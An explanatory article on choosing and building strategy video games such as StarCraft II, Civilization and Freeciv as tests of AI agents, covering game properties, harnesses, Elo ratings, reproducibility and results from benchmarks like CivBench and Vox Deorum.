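# Strategy video games as tests of AI agents: how to build them and what they can show

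## Strategy games, their built-in opponents and the agents that replace them

A strategy video game puts each player in charge of an economy, a territory and usually an army, and the player who manages them best wins. Most such games ship with computer opponents so that people can play alone. Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) replace these opponents with their own programs and study how well the programs plan, compete and behave. Most of this work uses real-time strategy games, such as StarCraft, or 4X games, such as Civilization.

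### What happens in a game

In a real-time strategy game all players act at once and the clock never stops. StarCraft: Brood War, which Blizzard Entertainment released in 1998, is the standard example. Each player begins with a small base and a few workers, who gather minerals and gas. The player spends these on more workers, buildings that train soldiers, or research that improves the soldiers. A player who puts everything into soldiers in the first minutes can attack before the opponent has any defence. This is called a rush. If the opponent survives it, the attacker is left with the weaker economy and will probably lose.

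Players can typically see only the parts of the map where they have units, so they may not see a rush coming. They have to send scouts to find out what the other side is building. Seeing only part of the game state is called partial observability.

According to *A Survey of Real-Time Strategy Game AI Research and Competition in StarCraft*, by Ontañón, Synnaeve and colleagues, StarCraft advances 24 times a second, so a player could in principle give a new order every 42 milliseconds to any of up to 200 units. Unit positions alone give about 10^1685 possible arrangements for 400 units on a map of ordinary size, compared with roughly 10^50 positions in chess. No program can search through that many, so most divide the problem by timescale. The survey estimates that a strategy (what to build, when to expand) lasts about three minutes, a tactical plan for a group of units about thirty seconds,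 and a decision about a single unit about one second. Much of the later research uses a coarser division between a strategic layer, which chooses broad aims and priorities, and a tactical layer, which moves the units and runs the cities to carry them out.

4X games are named for exploring, expanding, exploiting and exterminating. Those in the Civilization series are played in turns. *A Methodology for Player Modeling based on Machine Learning* (Machado, 2013) describes a game of Civilization IV as starting in 4000 BC, when the player chooses an empire and a leader. On the first turns the player founds a city, decides what it will build, picks a technology to research and sends a unit to explore the unseen part of the map. Each of these decisions leads to others. *DSGBench* (2025), a collection of game tests for language models, sorts the orders available in a Civilization-style game into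 five areas: units, cities, government, technology and diplomacy. According to *Vox Deorum* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025), a player can easily have about ten cities and fifty units to manage by the middle of a Civilization V game.

*CivBench* (2026), a benchmark that Andrews, Wilkinson and colleagues built on Civilization VI, lists six ways to win: science, culture, domination, religion, diplomacy and score. A science victory takes sustained research and then a series of space projects late in a game that can run past 300 turns. Because players can win without conquest, they can spend most of a game at peace, trading and bargaining with the rivals they hope to beat.

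The consequences of a decision may appear very late. A library built on turn 30 can help decide a space race on turn 280, but nothing on turn 31 shows whether building it was right. *SAGA* (2026), a paper on language-model agents in the free Civilization counterpart Freeciv, treats the final score, hundreds of turns away, as the only objective signal an agent gets. This makes it hard to work out which of thousands of earlier choices led to the result, a problem machine-learning researchers call credit assignment.

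### How a built-in AI works

The computer opponent that comes with a game, or with a player-made modification (a mod), is called its built-in AI. Despite the name, it usually does not learn. *Memory-Augmented State Machine Prompting* (2025) reports that the built-in AI in games such as StarCraft II and Age of Empires mainly uses two rule-based designs, finite state machines and behaviour trees. A finite state machine is always in one of a few named conditions, such as expanding, attacking or defending, and has rules for switching between them. For example, it may switch from expanding to defending if enemy soldiers enter the base. A behaviour tree arranges such checks in branches that the program runs through repeatedly, which makes it easier to keep several jobs going at once.

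Civilization IV's computer leaders share the same code but play differently because each one weights culture, gold, growth, military, religion and science differently, so one can be warlike and another studious. Machado reports only three settings for each weight: 0 for no preference, 2 for a weak one and 5 for a strong one.

Vox Populi, a large community mod for Civilization V, combines weights with search. Its tactical code searches the options open to a unit or a city, scores them and acts on the scores. Its strategic code mostly changes the weights used in the scoring, called "flavors", instead of giving direct orders. Chen and colleagues give the example of a strategy called LosingMoney, which makes the program less inclined to expand its armies and more likely to construct buildings that earn money, so a city that would have trained archers may build a market. This separation lets a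 researcher remove the part that sets the weights and leave the rest running.

Built-in AIs run fast, need little compute and play consistently, but they are easy to beat once a player has learned their patterns. StarCraft II's built-in AI has ten difficulty levels. Vinyals, Ewalds and colleagues (2017) note in *StarCraft II* that the three strongest cheat by taking extra resources or seeing what a player should not see, and they call the AI's strategies narrow and easily exploitable. Civilization II's built-in AI had a similar weakness. In *Learning to Win by Reading Manuals in a Monte-Carlo Framework* (2014), every method tested against it arrived at some form of rush, partly because that was the quickest way to win.

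In *AI Fallibility And The Chick Parabola* (2010), Soren Johnson, a designer and programmer of Civilization IV, lists what game AI handles badly: trust and betrayal, long-term investment, wars on several fronts, and traps that any human would notice. His main example is Empire: Total War, whose computer players could not coordinate ships and soldiers to invade by sea. This weakness bothers developers because players who discover it can stop guarding their coasts, and the game loses its interest just when they have mastered it. Johnson thinks giving the computer extra resources does not help, because it still has the same weakness.

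Designers write some built-in AIs partly to be enjoyable to beat, not just to win, which makes them awkward measures of skill. *Playing to Lose*, Designer Notes' reconstruction of a talk that Johnson gave in 2008, distinguishes "good" AI from "fun" AI and places Civilization somewhere between the two.

Researchers have their own reasons for replacing a game's built-in opponent with an agent. Vinyals and colleagues note that a game has a clear measure of success, runs the same way on every machine and often has a pool of expert human players for comparison. Its designers also set the difficulty for people, so a researcher cannot quietly adjust it to suit a favoured algorithm.

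### Agents that learn, and the software around them

A learned agent is a player whose decisions come from a trained model. For most of the field's history, training meant reinforcement learning, in which the agent acts, the environment returns a number called a reward, and the training procedure makes actions that led to more reward more likely.

The choice of reward matters a good deal. Vinyals and colleagues defined two for StarCraft II. The first is +1 for a win, 0 for a tie and −1 for a loss, which matches what the researcher wants but comes only once a game. The second follows the game's own running score, which rises as the player mines and falls as the player loses units and buildings. It gives constant feedback but tracks victory only to some extent. Chen and colleagues describe a problem this can cause in the Freeciv study *CivRealm*, where reinforcement-learning agents in full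 games produced too many units, which raised the score in the short term, and neglected expansion.

An agent also needs opponents to train against. In self-play, these are copies or earlier versions of itself, so they improve as the agent does, and researchers need no records of human games.

Developers train large language models on huge quantities of general text, and a model may never have played a turn of the game. In a language-model agent, the model reads the game state and chooses actions. It cannot access the game by itself, so researchers build a harness, the software that supplies it with observations, tools, memory and instructions. On a typical turn, the harness writes out the game state as text, adds the instructions and any stored notes, and sends everything to the model. It then finds a command in the model's reply and passes it to the game.

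Harnesses differ a great deal in the information and tools they give a model. The basic language agent in *CivRealm* (2024) sees a five-by-five area of tiles around each unit. It writes a thought, then some reasoning, then a command, which may be a game action or a search of the manual and past play. *Digital Player* (2025) uses Unciv, a remake of Civilization V. Its prompt includes the agent's ten most recent notifications and twenty recent world events, and the agent can call a simulator that plays about ten rounds ahead in a second, assuming diplomatic relations don't change. The Civilization VI benchmark *CivBench* supplies 76 tools and a layer that narrates the game in text. A model with a simulator has help that a model with only a small view of the map lacks, so each result depends on the harness as well as the model.

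### From Atari to models with no training on the game

Researchers have long used games to measure progress in AI. Science News' *AI can learn real-world skills from playing StarCraft and Minecraft* recalls IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. DeepMind has been central to more recent work, which Moufarek and Bolton (2026) describe from inside the company in *From Atari to EVE Online*. Its Deep Q-Network learned 49 Atari games from raw pixels, with no engineering for any particular game. AlphaGo defeated Lee Sedol at Go in 2016, and AlphaGo Zero then surpassed it through self-play alone. Go players take turns and see the whole board, whereas players of StarCraft II and the online team battle game Dota 2 act at the same time and see only part of the map. By 2019, AlphaStar had reached Grandmaster level in StarCraft II, and OpenAI Five had reached the level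 of world champions in Dota 2.

Progress in Civilization was slower and piecemeal. *Terra Nova* (2025) traces it back to a 2010 program by Amato and Shani, which learned only to choose among four ready-made styles of play in Civilization IV. Cicero, which plays the negotiation board game Diplomacy, falls between agents trained for one game and general models. Its developers took an existing language model and trained it further on a large body of Diplomacy transcripts, according to *Large Language Models and Games* (2024). By 2025 Chen and colleagues could skip this further training. They ran more than 1,400 full games of Civilization V in which a general-purpose language model set the strategy and the built-in AI carried it out. The training text of such a model may well include strategy guides, so "never trained on the game" means only that the model has not practised it.

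### Win rate and Elo

The simplest way to report a result is the win rate, the share of its games that an agent wins. What counts as a good win rate depends on the number of players and how strong the opponents are. Two equal players would each win 50% of their games if there were no draws, but Chen and colleagues ran four-player games, in which an agent no better than its rivals would win about 25%. Winning 90% of games against professionals shows much more skill than winning 90% against a weak built-in AI.

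An Elo rating tries to put players who have met different opponents on one scale. Each player gets a number R, and the difference between two numbers predicts who will win:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

If the ratings are equal, the exponent is zero and the probability is one half. A lead of 100 points gives A about a 64% chance, 200 points about 76%, and 400 points about 91%, or odds of ten to one. The formula can also convert results into a rating gap, so a player who wins three games in four is about 191 points ahead of the opponent. Predictions depend only on the difference between ratings, so adding 1,000 to everyone's rating changes none of them, and ratings from two pools of players can't be compared unless some players have competed in both.

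Researchers fit the ratings to a table of results, and the fitted ratings can hide details of those results. An agent that has won every game has no finite rating under this formula, because no finite gap between ratings predicts a certain win. A single number per agent also cannot represent a cycle in which A usually beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Strategy games can easily produce such cycles. For example, a rush beats a player who invested everything in the economy, a solid defence beats the rush, and the investor outgrows the defender. The formula also covers only two players. For a four-player game, researchers must first convert each result into pairs, perhaps by counting the winner as having beaten each of the other three, and different conversion rules can give different ratings.

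### Three uses of a game

Researchers put agents into strategy games for three purposes, which need different evidence.

A game can be a training ground for a skill or method that works elsewhere. Science News reports that after OpenAI trained its Dota 2 team, its programmers reused the algorithms to teach a robotic hand to manipulate objects. Only the training method carried over, not the trained Dota player. Google DeepMind now has similar hopes for EVE Online, a space game in which thousands of people share one universe. Moufarek and Bolton describe a programme that begins in an offline copy of the game and aims at memory and at planning over weeks or longer. Evidence that such training transfers has to come from the outside task rather than from beating a champion at the game. Ideally, the system would be compared with a similar one that had no training in the game.

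A game can also be used to measure an agent's ability. The result is then the evidence, so it matters who the opponents were, what the harness supplied and how many games the agent played. Treating the result as a measure of planning in general also requires data showing that agents which do well in the game plan well elsewhere.

The third use is to observe conduct, and for that it may hardly matter who wins. This requires a full record of the choices and a comparison group that faced the same situation. *Human vs. Machine* (2024) compares expert humans with language models in a wargame about the United States and China. The humans received a briefing with slides, while the models received prompts that included some extra instructions. Readers of any such comparison have to check for differences like these. Breaking a treaty in Civilization can be a legal and sensible move, so an agent that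 breaks one has not yet shown a general readiness to betray. To test for that readiness, a researcher has to change the story and the payoffs and see whether the behaviour persists.

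## Choosing a game that can answer the question

It is safer to start from the ability or conduct being studied than from a favourite game, because a researcher who starts from the game may end up measuring whatever it happens to reward. The next step is to list the properties a game needs to show that ability or conduct. For example, a game without allies cannot show how an agent treats its allies. Licences, software and cost should be checked only after that. These checks eliminate many candidates, but passing them doesn't make a game suitable for the question.

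### The properties a question needs

*DSGBench* matches games to five abilities. It tests strategic planning in StarCraft II, Civilization, Diplomacy and the board game Stratego, and real-time decisions in StarCraft II and the fighting game Street Fighter III. It tests social reasoning and teamwork in Diplomacy and Werewolf, a party game in which some players hide their roles, and adaptive learning in four of these six games. StarCraft II can test both planning and real-time decisions because the benchmark uses different scenarios, one about building an economy and one about a rush. *DSGBench* doesn't measure social reasoning in Civilization, although players negotiate in that game. The abilities a game tests therefore depend largely on the scenario and on what the researcher records.

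*Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes environments by eight attributes, including timing, observability and stochasticity (how much chance affects what happens). For strategy games, the length of play and the structure of the competition also matter.

The length of a game determines whether early choices have time to help or hurt the player. According to *CivRealm*, people typically finish a StarCraft game within 30 minutes, while a game of Civilization can take hours or days. A study of long-term investment needs a longer game, but the same budget will cover fewer of them.

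A game must have hidden information to test scouting, memory or bluffing, and it can hide information in more than one way. In Terra Nova, an open environment modelled on Civilization V, once an agent's units leave a region it has explored, the agent still sees the terrain but no longer sees enemy units there. It can also work out that somebody has discovered a technology, but it can't see who.

The number of players determines what kind of bargaining is possible. In a two-player game with one winner, whatever helps one side hurts the other, so neither has a reason to make a deal. A third player makes both alliances and betrayal worthwhile. Games with fixed teams can test coordination, but a study of broken promises needs alliances that players can form and leave during play. Freeciv allows this, and its number of players can change when a revolt splits an empire or one player conquers another.

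When a game has more than one victory path worth taking, a researcher can see whether an agent chose a sensible goal and recognised what its rivals were pursuing. A game with a single way to win shows only how well the agent pursues that goal.

A game that otherwise suits the question can be a poor choice if it runs in real time, because an agent that loses may have judged badly or answered too late. A turn-based game removes the second explanation, so it suits questions about planning by language models, whose replies can take many seconds.

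### Whether anyone can run the test again

A test that only one laboratory can run once is weak evidence, so the first practical things to check are the game's licence and its engine, the program that applies the rules. Commercial games have skilled human players to compare agents with, and StarCraft II also has official support for AI research. Blizzard's *The StarCraft II API Has Arrived* announces a Linux version, packs of anonymised human games, offline matches between programs, and an interface through which programs can control the game. To open the Linux, map and replay files, researchers have to accept Blizzard's AI and machine learning licence, which they do by typing the password "iagreetotheeula".

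Civilization VI is harder to use. Running new games on the benchmark *CivBench* requires a copy of the game, and the debugging connection it uses accepts only one client, which limits experiments with several agents. Each full game takes 2 to 8 hours and costs about $31 to $229 in model fees. Fifty games would cost about $1,550 to $11,450 and still give an imprecise estimate of an agent's win rate. An agent that won 20 of the 50 would have a 95% interval of roughly 28% to 54%. *CivBench* publishes its logs and analysis code, so others can at least recompute its results without the game.

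Researchers can inspect and change the rules of open remakes such as Freeciv and Unciv, and run many copies without buying any. But these remakes are different games from the ones they imitate, so a result in Unciv can't be assumed to hold in Civilization V. Volunteers also keep changing them, so researchers have to record the exact version they used, as they would for a commercial game.

Seeds, saved states and replays all help with repetition, but they are easily confused. A seed is the number that starts a game's random number generator, so reusing it can produce the same map or the same dice rolls. A saved state lets play resume from the middle of a game. A replay is a recording that lets people watch what happened but may not let them change a decision and continue. To test what would have followed from a different choice, a researcher needs saved states, and also control of the seed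 to keep chance from distorting the comparison.

Freeciv lets researchers continue a saved game many times with different random seeds. *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and colleagues, 2026) tests how well language models forecast the future of simulated worlds, and it uses these repeated runs to estimate the true probabilities for comparison. The researchers had the built-in AI play eight five-player games to turn 60, saved them, and continued each save 1,000 times to turn 210 with a different seed each time. The 8,000 continuations took about three hours on 27 cloud machines and filled 92 gigabytes.

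Even so, five continuations stopped at a fixed turn and did so again when Lee and colleagues reran them, so the team replaced them with new seeds. They also replaced two in which the civilization through which their software observed the game had died. The second kind of replacement is riskier because it selects games by their outcome. Here it could shift a frequency over 1,000 runs by at most 0.001, but a researcher who discards every game in which the tested agent dies early will exclude its worst defeats from the results. Researchers should therefore decide how to handle failed runs before the first game.

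Fixing the random seeds does not guarantee that a game can be repeated exactly. *CivBench* fixes the map and game seeds for each Civilization VI scenario, but play can still diverge. A repeat also depends on the game version, its expansions and the instructions to the model. *Rome Wasn't Built in One Turn* (Liu, Che and colleagues, 2026) uses a system called CivHarness to check that the same save, seed and actions in Freeciv reproduce the same state. *Emergence World* (2026), a study of language-model agents in a continuously running simulated society, warns that exact reproduction also depends on vendors keeping old model versions available.

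The following table compares eight candidates. All of them hide part of the game from each player.

| Game | Pace and length | Rivals and alliances | Ways to win | Licence and access | Saves, seeds and replays |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarCraft II | Real time, usually under 30 minutes | Usually one rival, no alliances | 1 | Commercial, with an official interface for programs | Seeds and recordings; a patch may change the recording format |
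| Freeciv | Turns, hours to days | Several rivals, whose number can change; alliances shift | Conquest, science or score | Free and open source | Seeds and saves; researchers can branch from any saved turn |
| Unciv | Turns, hours | Several rivals, with diplomacy | Several, modelled on Civilization V | Free and open source | Saves; a simulator can play a copy of the state forward |
| Civilization V | Turns, hours | Several rivals, with diplomacy | 4, plus score at the time limit | Commercial; part of the code is open to modders | Saves; exact repetition needs checking |
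| Civilization VI | Turns, hours | Several rivals; alliances shift | 6 | Commercial; access through a debugging connection | Seeds and saves, but play can diverge |
| Beyond All Reason | Real time, usually under an hour | Often large teams, normally fixed at the start | 1 | Free and open source | Recordings |
| Terra Nova | Turns, around 300 | Five rivals, who can trade and make peace | 4 | Open code | Seeded maps and recordings |
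| EVE Online | Real time, with no end | Thousands of players in shifting alliances | None set by the game | Commercial; offline copy for a research partner | No public details for the offline copy |

Comparison tables in research papers need careful reading because designers choose columns that show what is special about their own environment. In the *CivRealm* table, CivRealm is the only environment with all nine listed properties. Terra Nova does equally well in the *Terra Nova* table, which omits CivRealm even though CivRealm also offers alliances, hidden information and several ways to win. A column matters to another researcher only if their question requires that property.

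### Full games and mini-games

A mini-game isolates one part of a larger game, such as a battle between two groups of units. *CivRealm* includes ten types, covering development, battle and diplomacy, with 10,000 generated examples of each. The mini-games use the full game's rules on smaller maps with fewer players, and an agent can play both through the same interface. The reinforcement-learning agents that *CivRealm* tested did reasonably well in the mini-games, but neither they nor the language-model agents made substantial progress in the full game.

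That gap is informative because an agent may be able to manage a battle and develop a city but unable to decide which to spend the next ten turns on. A mini-game can't reveal this failure, since its designer has already decided what the agent will work on.

In a full game, by contrast, so much happens that the cause of a defeat is hard to find. *Two-Bridge* (Panda, Ambadkar and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple agents already reach the top scores in StarCraft II's mini-games, while rewards in the full game are sparse and noisy. The paper introduces a set of maps between the two, which removes resource gathering, base building and hidden information but keeps long-distance movement and combat between small groups. The maps are a reasonable choice for studying movement, but they can't be used to study scouting because nothing is hidden.

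### Terra Nova and the case for combined challenges

Trevor McInroe argues for using the full game in *Terra Nova* (November 2025). He calls Terra Nova a comprehensive challenge environment, meaning a single environment where hidden information, delayed consequences, a huge range of actions and other difficulties occur together and affect one another. A collection of unrelated games does not qualify, because an agent could master every Atari game by learning a separate routine for each and recognising which one to use, without having to trade one difficulty off against another. McInroe accepts that environments with one isolated challenge are useful for targeted studies, but he wants the combined kind as a benchmark because challenges outside games rarely occur one at a time.

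The design starts six players on one landmass, each with a settler and a warrior. The map generator gives every player's region a resource that is common there and rare elsewhere, so each player has something the others want. McInroe expects players who refuse to trade to fall behind. On each turn an agent sets about 450 controls, with between two and 2,772 options each, which allows around 10^745 combinations. Many of these combinations will differ in ways that hardly matter, so their number doesn't measure the game's difficulty.

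Each of the four types of victory requires different preparation. A player wins by science after completing the Apollo Program and building six parts of a space shuttle, and by domination after capturing every other capital. A cultural victory requires the player's tourism to exceed the total culture each rival has accumulated. A diplomatic victory requires 12 votes in a congress that meets every 30 turns. Building laboratories speeds up the shuttle but doesn't earn votes, so an agent has to judge which type of victory it can achieve while its five rivals do the same.

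By default, the environment rewards general good play, such as growing cities and building wonders. Researchers can instead reward only victory, and StarCraft II offers a similar choice.

The release includes 10,000 maps, so researchers can train agents on some and test them on others, and the software can run many games in parallel. The example code leaves the actions of all six players to the researcher, who must find suitable opponents before a result means much. The paper presents no results from agents, so its support for combining challenges comes from the game's design, not yet from experiments. An agent's failure when it faces every challenge at once shows little about what to fix, so it helps to run the full game first to see whether the agent copes, then use mini-games or altered saves to locate the problem.

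### EVE Online

Google DeepMind's partnership with Fenris Creations, the studio behind EVE Online, takes the idea of a combined challenge furthest. Moufarek and Bolton name four abilities that they want the game to exercise:

- continual learning, or acquiring new skills without losing old ones;
- memory over periods much longer than a model's context window, the amount of text it can take in at once;
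- planning over weeks, months or years;
- dealing with many other agents who cooperate, compete, negotiate and trade.

EVE Online has run since 2003, with a player-supplied market and an economy that spans thousands of star systems. A player can spend months building an alliance and lose it in a war that began before the player joined. The game has no turn limit to cut such plans short, unlike most tests based on Civilization.

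The research starts in an offline copy of EVE Online, away from live players. It then moves to EVE Frontier, a related game whose programmable structures allow the rules of the world to change. The partners want to study how people and agents coexist there. They would consider bringing agents into EVE Online itself and EVE Vanguard, a first-person shooter in the same universe, only once the agents are mature.

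This order protects the players, who did not agree to risk their ships in an experiment. But the first stage lacks the human society that makes EVE unusual. The trading partners and enemies will have to be other programs, and success among them will be poor evidence of how well an agent negotiates with people. EVE also has no final victory, so the researchers must decide what counts as doing well.

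Access is a further weakness. Video Games Chronicle's *Eve Online studio CCP Games is rebranding* reports that Google took a minority stake in the studio as part of the arrangement, and outside researchers have no comparable route to the offline copy. The programme also depends on one company. The Nosy Gamer's *Fenris Creations Announces A Second Round Of Layoffs In Three Weeks* (2026) cites Icelandic reports of 25 job cuts in Reykjavik, after nine on the EVE Frontier team earlier in November. The Icelandic company had 165 employees at the end of 2025, so the 25 cuts equal about 15% of that workforce. These reports don't indicate that the research has stopped, but its second stage relies on EVE Frontier, whose team was cut first.

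### An example: does the agent notice a slow threat?

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether an agent notices a danger that grows quietly. The researcher must first define the danger and what counts as noticing it. The danger could be a rival's progress toward a peaceful victory, which takes dozens of turns, involves no attack, and can be stopped for most of that time. The agent counts as noticing it if it looks up the rival's progress, or changes its plans in response, while it can still intervene.

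Most of the properties the game needs follow from this definition. The game must be long and offer at least one way to win without conquest. The threat must be visible only to an agent that looks for it, and the agent must have some way to stop the rival. StarCraft II is a poor fit because its threats develop within minutes, and an agent that is merely slow to respond could appear inattentive. Terra Nova's cultural and diplomatic victories would work, but only if the opponents can pursue them.

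Civilization VI is well suited to testing whether agents look for information they aren't given. A rival can win by converting the other civilizations to its religion, and an agent using *CivBench* learns of this only if it checks. Agents are instructed to check all six victory types every 20 turns. In all 20 defeats in the study, a check would have revealed the coming victory at least 20 turns before the end, and in eight of them the agent didn't check during those last 20 turns.

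The figure shows that agents failed to look, but not that looking would have prevented their defeats, as the benchmark's designers acknowledge. A count of defeats also leaves out any threat that an agent spotted and defeated. Testing whether the threat itself changes what the agent does requires a controlled comparison, and Freeciv is better for this despite its simpler diplomacy. A researcher can save a game in the middle, make two versions that differ only in whether a rival is close to completing a spaceship, and run the agent many times from each. The harness must show the rival's progress only on request, so that the agent has to look for the threat to notice it.

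Before paying for a language model, the researcher should run two scripted players from the same saved games. One checks its rivals every ten turns and attacks the leader when necessary, and the other never checks. If both lose equally often, the threat is probably unstoppable for players of that strength. If both survive, the threat is harmless. The agent's attention can affect the result only when the player that checks does clearly better, so only those saves are worth using.

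### Signs of a poor choice

Running simple programs first also exposes many unsuitable games. For *Legal Is Not Good*, Lucca (2026) wrote a small two-player empire game called hexfolk, partly so that its rules could not have been in any model's training data. The game lasts at most 30 rounds and has no hidden information. Lucca tested it with five programs that use no trained model. A program that looked one move ahead beat random play in 97% of games, and a priority list of a few lines beat the one-move program in 69%. The game's own tuned AI beat the priority list in 65%, and a deeper search beat the tuned AI in 91%. These results are a good sign, because better play kept winning more often and no short set of rules was unbeatable.

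The ladder also affects how to interpret the language models' results. Two small models, with 3 and 8 billion parameters, never made an illegal move when the software offered them only legal ones, but they lost every game to the priority list and did worse than random play. The larger one won 10% of its 50 games against the random player. Without the random player for comparison, readers might have mistaken the models' consistently legal moves for modest skill. Lucca tested no frontier models, so the result covers only small ones.

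If one simple strategy wins every match, a game can't distinguish stronger agents, because they can do no better than copy it. The test then measures whether they found that strategy. The early rushes against Civilization II's built-in AI show this risk. The fault may lie with the opponent rather than the game, which researchers can check by writing a player designed solely to counter the strategy. If the counter works, the game is sound but needs better opponents. If no counter works, the researchers must change the rules or the map, or choose another game.

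A game with several victory paths can likewise turn out to have only one that agents win by. All three wins in the 23 Civilization VI games of *CivBench* were science victories. Three wins are too few to show that the other paths are useless to these agents, but if the pattern held over a hundred games on varied maps, a test with six ways to win would have only one in practice. So few wins also make it hard to tell the models apart, and *CivBench* found no reliable difference between them in wins or final score.

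An uneven starting position can also produce a false winner. Lucca had each pair of players meet twice on every map, swapping seats between games, and found that the first seat won 51.5% of decided games between the reference programs, which is close enough to even. If the first seat had won 70%, a study that always gave it to the favoured agent would have reported the seat's advantage as the agent's.

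## Deciding how much of the built-in opponent to replace

A game's built-in AI does everything a player has to do, from choosing how to win to moving each scout. Researchers can have an agent take over all of this work or only part of it, and their choice determines what a result can show. An agent that runs everything may lose because of bad plans or clumsy moves, and researchers can't tell which from the final score. If the built-in code still moves the units, neither clumsy nor skilful moves can be attributed to the agent.

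Researchers have tried four arrangements:

| What the model does | What it costs | What it tests | What it leaves untested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | Many model calls per turn and a large harness | Planning and execution together | Either skill on its own |
| Strategy | One round of decisions per turn, plus access to the game's code | Choosing aims and priorities | Moving units and running cities |
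| Diplomacy | A decision every few turns | Bargaining, and choosing allies and enemies | Most of the economy and all of the fighting |
| Writes a program that plays | Model fees while writing, almost nothing during play | Foreseeing situations and coding a response to them | Handling anything the program's author did not foresee |

### Replacing everything

*CivRealm* tested two agents that controlled a whole civilization in Freeciv. The simpler one gives each unit its own copy of the language model, and no copy receives information about the whole empire. The other, Mastaba, adds a copy that acts as an adviser, reviewing the cities, units and threats at the start of each turn and sending suggestions to the other copies. Both ran on GPT-3.5-turbo and played 50 games, five on each of ten maps.

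Mastaba grew much faster than the simpler agent. In one pair of games, it had explored and settled more land by turn 113 than the simpler agent had by turn 210. But Freeciv sends pirates against a player whose score passes a threshold, and Mastaba could not hold them off. Because Mastaba reached the threshold sooner, the simpler agent outlived it in some games. Ranking the two by survival time could therefore have favored the agent that was worse at building.

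GPT-3.5-turbo is weak by current standards, so its failure doesn't show that full replacement can't work. In the 2026 benchmark *CivBench*, newer models played Civilization VI directly to the end, though they lost most of their games.

According to *SAGA*, when a model plans for the whole empire in a single reply, the plan tends to focus on an approaching army, and granaries and marketplaces go unbuilt. SAGA's planner therefore writes separate plans for city production, garrisons, civilian units, the army and the government. An emergency can then change the army's plan without changing the others. Six kinds of controller, all running on the same language model as the planner, turn the plans into actions.

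In the CivRealm environment, SAGA had a higher average final score than five other language-model agents and was the only one significantly ahead of all the others on city development. Because the comparison covers only language-model agents, it shows progress among agents that fully replace the built-in opponent, but not how SAGA compares with Freeciv's own AI.

This arrangement is expensive mainly because it requires so many decisions. An empire with ten cities and fifty units needs about sixty model calls a turn if each has its own controller. Chen and colleagues estimate that this would take at least ten times as many requests as using a model only to set the strategy.

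Even an agent that replaces the whole built-in opponent usually leaves some work to ordinary code. In SAGA, fixed rules calculate which enemy threatens which city and describe the danger in words, because language models are unreliable at working out distances from coordinates. The instructions in the Civilization VI benchmark recommend setting a scout to explore automatically. Researchers who say an agent plays the whole game should list such help.

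### Replacing only the strategy: Vox Deorum

Vox Deorum, the system that Chen and colleagues built on the Vox Populi mod for Civilization V, switches off the built-in AI's strategic code wherever the language model makes the decision, but leaves the tactical code running.

A cycle begins when the agent's civilization finishes its turn. The software writes out the game state in Markdown, a plain-text format with headings and lists. This report covers progress toward each type of victory, the current strategy and available options, the other players, the cities, the military situation, and events since the last decision. It shows the model no more of the map than a human player would see, but it includes some of the built-in AI's judgements, such as which rival is the main competitor and which side dominates each military zone.

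The model then makes its choices from menus:

- a grand strategy, which is one of conquest, culture, the spaceship or the United Nations;
- economic and military strategies to support it;
- the next technology to research and the next social policy to adopt;
- a diplomatic persona, made up of scores for traits such as boldness, loyalty and deceptiveness.

The agent can also leave everything as it is. Either way, it must write down its reason, which it reads on the next turn. Its only memory is that reason and its previous choices.

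The model's choices of technologies and policies take effect directly. Its other choices mostly work through the "flavor" weights that steer the mod's tactical code. EarlyExpansion, for example, raises the priority of settlers, which slows short-term development, and WinningWars makes attacks more likely. The model never orders a particular city to build a settler or a particular archer to shoot.

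All this happens while the other players take their turns. Chen and colleagues estimate that GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, needs 14.8 seconds for an average turn, about two to read 53,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) and almost thirteen to write 1,500. A human opponent often takes several minutes, so nobody has to wait for the model. The drawback is that the model decides before it sees its rivals' moves. If one of them attacks in the meantime, the tactical code has to respond using priorities the model chose before the attack.

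A typical decision can be modest. In one published example, the model leads Poland on turn 12, with one city and a strategy of culture and early expansion. It notes that the city has grown, that a shrine will be ready in two turns and that a nearby foreign warrior seems harmless, and it changes nothing.

The menu in this example also contains advice. The option to stop producing settlers comes with a suggestion to consider it once good sites have run out. Some of the strategic judgement in Vox Deorum therefore comes from whoever wrote the menu. A test of unaided strategy would need descriptions without such advice.

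### What the 2,327 games showed

Chen and colleagues compared three strategists in the same seat of a four-player game. The built-in strategy played 919 games, GPT-OSS-120B played 983, and GLM-4.6, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, played 425. The standard built-in AI controlled the other three players. The game assigned civilizations at random, and the analysis adjusted for their differing strengths.

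| | Built-in strategy | GPT-OSS-120B | GLM-4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Games | 919 | 983 | 425 |
| Survival | 97.3% | 97.5% | 97.6% |
| Win rate against the built-in strategy, in percentage points | – | −2.65 (p = 0.182) | −1.61 (p = 0.534) |
| Changes of strategy per 100 turns | 51.6 | 34.0 | 13.9 |

Neither difference in win rate is statistically significant, but that doesn't prove the strategists are equally good. The p-values imply 95% intervals of roughly −6.5 to +1.2 percentage points for GPT-OSS-120B and −6.7 to +3.5 for GLM-4.6. The games rule out a large gap, but they are consistent with a true deficit of six points, which would mean about a quarter fewer wins than the expected rate of 25%.

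The models played quite differently from the built-in strategy. GPT-OSS-120B spent 44 percentage points more of its time pursuing domination. The share of its victories won by domination was 31.5 points higher, and the share won by culture was 23 points lower. GLM-4.6 leaned less towards conquest. It spent more time than the built-in strategy on both domination and culture, and its 7-point rise in domination victories could be due to chance.

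All the games took place on tiny maps with three rivals, which may make conquest unusually attractive. A preference for domination in these games might weaken on a large map, where the player would have to capture more capitals.

### What a game costs

GPT-OSS-120B read an average of 20.35 million tokens per game and wrote about 0.555 million. The prices that Chen and colleagues quote are $0.04 per million tokens read and $0.20 per million written, so the average cost is:

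20.35 × $0.04 + 0.555 × $0.20 = $0.814 + $0.111 ≈ $0.93

The cost of $0.93 a game is slightly more than the $0.86 in their paper, but both figures are approximate because token counts were missing for about 30% of games. At $0.93 each, the 983 games would cost about $910. Direct play in the Civilization VI benchmark costs $31 to $229 a game, so 983 games would cost at least $30,000.

Part of that saving comes from using a cheaper model rather than from the division of labour. The Civilization VI games mostly used Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which cost far more per token than GPT-OSS-120B.

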